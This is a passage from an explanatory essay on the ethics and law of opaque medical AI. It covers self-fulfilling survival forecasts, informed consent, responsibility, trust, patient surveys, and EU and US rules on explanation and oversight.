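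Forecasts can contain old value judgements too. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could improve predictions of survival but can't determine what chance of survival is too low to justify further treatment. They also warn of self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose 10 of every 100 patients with a certain brain injury would survive with full treatment, but doctors expect 80 of the 100 to die and withdraw their treatment, and all 80 die. If the other 20 are typical, two of them survive, and the hospital's records show a survival rate of 2%. A network trained on those records will predict 2% and pass validation on patients from the same wards, although 10% would survive with full treatment.

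Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking at patients whom doctors kept treating despite a poor forecast. Both require knowing how the records came about, but not reading the network's weights, which would not reveal the problem.

### Consent without the machine's reasons

A doctor needs a patient's informed consent before treatment, meaning the patient agrees after learning about the options and their risks. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that a black box makes this harder. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment the machine lists. But if the doctor doesn't know why the machine ranked one above the others, or what its estimated chance of success is based on, the patient may struggle to weigh the treatments by her own priorities.

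Blackman and Veerapen distinguish understanding how a decision came about from understanding its likely benefits and harms. They compare black boxes with idiopathic illnesses, which doctors diagnose and treat without knowing the cause. Durán and Jongsma similarly think a doctor must be able to explain what the suggested treatments would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm.

This covers nearly everything the woman with cancer has to decide. But if the machine predicts that she will live for 24 months when most patients live for 15, she may still reasonably ask what is different about her. The doctor can tell her how accurate such forecasts have been for similar patients, which is a good reason to believe the number but doesn't let her correct a mistake. If the forecast depends on her postcode and she moved house last month, she is the person most likely to notice the error,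 but only if someone tells her that the postcode mattered.

Other patients are too ill to consent, and relatives have to say what the patient would have wanted. Prince and colleagues report that relatives get this wrong in a third to a half of cases. A program that predicts preferences from facts such as a patient's age and sex might do better, but critics object that relying on it would mean treating her as a typical member of a group instead of respecting her own choice. Some of the same researchers have proposed training a program on material the patient produced. Even that program could miss a change of mind, since about 30% of patients' wishes about end-of-life care change over time. Prince and colleagues would therefore use such a prediction to inform the decision but not to settle it.

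### Care and the ability to explain

Chan's main claim, which goes beyond consent, is that doctors can't treat patients effectively and with respect for their dignity and autonomy unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. The American Medical Association's code of ethics gives patients a right to ask questions about their health and have them answered. Answers also have practical benefits. A patient who refuses to believe an upsetting diagnosis may accept it once she hears the evidence, and patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to keep to a treatment. A doctor may also need to know roughly how a treatment works to relieve its side effects without undermining it.

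Several of these reasons concern things a doctor knows even when she uses a black box. If it recommends chemotherapy, she still knows what chemotherapy does to the body. If it finds a tumour on a scan, she can order a biopsy and show the patient the result. The loss of knowledge is greatest when the machine's output is the only evidence, for example when a network predicts from a heart trace that a patient who feels well is likely to die soon.

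Chan would allow doctors to use black boxes in two situations. One is when a patient's outlook is so poor that the possible benefits clearly outweigh the loss of explanation. The other is when the doctor uses the machine as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker. The doctor decides first, and accepts a different suggestion from the machine only if she can confirm it independently.

How well the second rule works depends on how many of the machine's suggestions the doctor can confirm. In the earlier example, the doctor is right about 850 of 1,000 patients and the machine is right about 900, including 135 of the 150 she gets wrong. If she can confirm 90 of those 135 corrections and never accepts a bad suggestion, she will be right about 940 patients, more than the machine alone. But she will still misdiagnose the other 45 patients, whom the machine diagnosed correctly. If she can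 confirm only 40 corrections, she will be right about 890 patients, ten fewer than if she had always deferred to the machine.

A doctor may also accept bad suggestions. Chan recognises that the machine can bias doctors, and suggests that novices avoid it until they have more experience. But experience only partly protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

Chan also challenges London's comparison with lithium. Doctors don't know how the drug works, but they know which factors led them to prescribe it, and would hesitate if the trials had included few people of the patient's age. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can do the same with a black box by comparing her patient with the people in its training data. The developer would have to publish a description of those people, but that is much easier to provide than an explanation of each output.

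### Who answers for a mistake

When a doctor makes a mistake, people expect her to explain how it happened and to answer for it. Some philosophers fear that AI will create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over a system to be held responsible for the harm it causes. Durán and Jongsma disagree, pointing out that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, though many could not fully explain how a scanner works.

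The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a radiologist who has forgotten the physics still knows that metal implants distort the image and that movement blurs it, and she can often see when this has happened. Nobody can give her a similar list for a neural network. Durán and Jongsma add in their response to critics that responsibility includes preventing harm as well as answering for it afterwards, so doctors should learn to recognise risks and watch for a decline in their own skills. That is sensible, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that even well-trained doctors would miss many of the machine's errors. If a hospital blames a doctor for missing an error that most of her colleagues would also have missed, it holds someone responsible but does not protect the next patient. Chan notes that people may also call a doctor irresponsible if she overrules the machine and turns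 out to be wrong.

Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, think the usual difficulty is too many candidates for responsibility, not too few. They discuss a "digital tumour board", a neural network that uses doctors' past decisions to score treatments for breast cancer. If its advice harms a patient, the developer, the seller, the hospital or the doctor who followed the advice might be responsible. Hospitals already face this kind of problem. In Germany the head of a department is legally responsible for it, the management is responsible for staff and equipment, and a patient can sue the doctor who treated her. Bleher and Braun argue that a responsibility gap arises only if people fail to sort out these overlapping duties. They mention the philosopher Daniel Tigard's comparison with pets, whose owners have to pay for damage they could not foresee or directly control.

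The pet comparison shows that the law can make someone pay for harm without an explanation of why it occurred. The EU's revised product liability directive, which counts software as a product, takes a similar approach for products sold after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. This helps patients get compensation from manufacturers, but it doesn't decide how much blame a doctor deserves. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of the field, describes the division of professional and legal responsibility as not fully resolved.

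### Trust and reliance

London holds that if the aim is to win people's trust, a system's accuracy compared with the alternatives must be a central concern. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, replies that accuracy can justify relying on a machine but not trusting it. He imagines a burglar who plans a break-in around a homeowner's habit of going out at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to leave, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. By contrast, a man in pain who goes to his doctor of 15 years does trust that doctor.

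Some philosophers say that trust differs from reliance because it involves believing that the other person has goodwill towards you or takes your interests to heart. Others say that it involves thinking they ought to do what you trust them to do, so that you can blame them if they don't try. A machine has no goodwill, and nobody would blame the software itself for a fatal misdiagnosis. Hatherley concludes that trusting an AI system makes no more sense than trusting the sun to rise. He fears that if machines become more accurate than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will come to depend on something that cannot care about them. Patients may also lose practical benefits, because those who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and accept treatment.

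Andrea Ferrario and colleagues replied that trust need not follow the pattern of relationships between people. In their view, someone trusts a medical AI if she relies on it while doing little to monitor or control the things that make it trustworthy. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an international panel of experts similarly defined trust as giving an AI system discretion over a particular health care task, and agreed that people should promote such trust only where it is justified.

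The disagreement is largely about how to use the word "trust". Ferrario's definition has a practical advantage because it turns trust into a question of how much checking a hospital can safely give up. Hatherley's argument gives no special reason to avoid black boxes, since qSOFA has no goodwill either, and a doctor who blindly followed its score would leave her patient in the same position. He fears that doctors will lose their authority to a machine, however readable it is. That is less of a concern if the doctor remains in charge of the treatment and the patient can still trust her.

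### The case against a general duty to explain

Because of these objections, some critics would bar hospitals from using AI that isn't explainable. The philosopher Michael Da Silva argues against such a rule in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Under his broad definition, a system is explainable if someone can identify the factors most likely to have produced an output and give plausible reasons why the system would use them. A black box with a post hoc explanation from LIME or SHAP might qualify.

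His first objection is that the rule is too imprecise. It would have to specify whether doctors must actually understand a system or only be able to in principle, and whether a post hoc explanation is enough. Regulators, doctors and patients also need different things. His second objection is that explanations are often neither necessary nor sufficient for the benefits people expect from them. He cites Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who in 2019 found racial bias in a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program scored patients by predicting the cost of their care. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with records of how ill the patients were. Knowing that the program was designed to predict costs helped, but nobody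 had to explain any single score.

Da Silva also answers a political argument by Jocelyn Maclure, which draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason. Under this idea, people who exercise political power should justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Maclure thinks that opaque systems can't meet this standard. Da Silva considers two interpretations of the standard. If it requires an account of how the system reaches its decisions, it is as imprecise as the other demands. If it requires reasons for allowing the system in medicine, a regulator can give them by citing evidence that the system is safe and accurate, even if the system is opaque.

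He defends using opaque systems that have passed rigorous tests, at least lower-risk ones, and wants public bodies to assess them. His argument is less convincing when a system distributes something scarce, such as dialysis machines, which Babic and colleagues would allocate with an interpretable model.

### What patients say they want

Survey results vary with the questions asked. In 2021 Thomas Ploug and colleagues had 1,027 Danes choose between hypothetical AI systems, then calculated how much each feature influenced their choices. A doctor's final responsibility for treatment had the most influence (46.8%), followed by an explanation of the decision (27.3%) and testing for discrimination (14.8%). All the other features, including how well the system performed, together accounted for the remaining 11%.

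In the same year, Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that were easier to explain. They preferred accuracy for two medical tasks, diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys with patients. For decisions about recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as much. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found in 2022 that people thought it important for AI to be interpretable, but generally put accuracy first when they had to choose.

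The Danish result doesn't necessarily contradict the others. In this kind of survey, a feature's influence depends on how much it varies between the options, so a small difference in accuracy will have little influence even if people care a lot about accuracy. The jurors' verdict is better evidence about the trade-off because they faced the conflict directly and had days to think about it, though there were only 36 of them. None of these results supports a ban on black boxes in medicine. People in the Danish survey seemed to care even more about having a doctor in charge than about explanations, and Durán and Jongsma cite a few interview studies in which patients also wanted doctors to stay involved.

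### What European law requires

A law can demand an explanation of a particular output, information about the system in general, or proof that the system performs well. The main European and American rules combine these in different ways:

| Rule | Explanation of the output | Information about the system | Proof of performance | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 (transparency) | No, but users must be able to interpret it | Yes | Accuracy figures in the instructions | December 2027, or August 2028 for medical devices |
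| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | No | Yes, about its abilities and limits | No | As for Article 13 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 (right to explanation) | Yes, of the main elements of the decision | The system's role in the decision | No | August 2026, for listed uses only |
| EU data protection law | Yes, for automated decisions | The logic involved | No | Already applies |
| EU medical device law | No | Yes, in the instructions | Yes | Already applies |
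| US medical device law | No | Yes, in the labelling | Yes | Already applies |
| US exemption for decision software | The basis of the recommendation | Yes | No | Already applies |

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval and AI for other listed uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. They must describe features that help explain its outputs only where applicable, so a neural network isn't automatically illegal. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

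Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override it and stop it. It mentions automation bias, but requires only that users be able to remain aware of it. The doctors in the Pakistani trials had taken courses on this kind of risk, and flawed advice still misled many of them. The Act's staff training requirement has also become weaker. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

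Articles 13 to 15 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The amended law also lets the European Commission limit Articles 9 to 15 for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection, and the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Medical device law has detailed rules on testing, so it should be easier to find equivalent protection there for accuracy than for users' ability to interpret an output.

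Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving patients a right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision can ask whoever used the AI to explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only uses listed in Annex III of the Act. A patient could invoke it if a hospital used AI to decide how urgently to treat her in an emergency, but not if a program misread her scan and that program counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

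The right has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because, as White & Case point out, the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in another chapter. But Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the postponement covers the first three sections of that chapter, and the first contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful how much use anyone can make of the right before December 2027.

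Data protection law already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

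A hospital can give the kind of explanation the court describes even for a black box. It could change one fact in a patient's record, run the system again and report the difference, as in the flu example, without knowing anything about the weights. But the right generally applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a hospital can usually avoid it by having a doctor make the final decision. That position is harder to defend if the doctor almost always accepts the output. The same court ruled in an earlier case, in 2023, that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A patient might argue the same about a risk score that doctors routinely follow.

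For most medical AI in Europe, the main requirement today is proof of performance. Before selling a device, the manufacturer must carry out a clinical evaluation showing that it is safe and works as intended, and an outside body checks all but the lowest-risk devices. The evaluation does not have to include a randomised trial.

### What American law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration also judges medical devices mainly by evidence of safety and performance, and doesn't require manufacturers to explain individual outputs. Most AI devices reach the market after their manufacturers show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Manufacturers often do this with tests on stored scans or records, without a trial that measures patients' health. A company can therefore sell a black box in the United States on much weaker evidence than London recommends.

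Transparency matters more for software that the agency doesn't regulate as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals, provided it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, so the Swedish mammography program and the Taiwanese alerts could not qualify. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. The agency's guidance recommends describing the method, the data behind it and any validation results in plain language. In January 2026 the agency revised its guidance to relax its approach to software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

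The exemption is based on an idea similar to Chan's co-pilot rule, that a doctor who can check the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is bad. The experiments on readable models and on doctors who received flawed advice give little support for this. A company whose software qualifies doesn't have to show the agency that its recommendations are accurate, and a tool as easy to read as qSOFA can still predict poorly.
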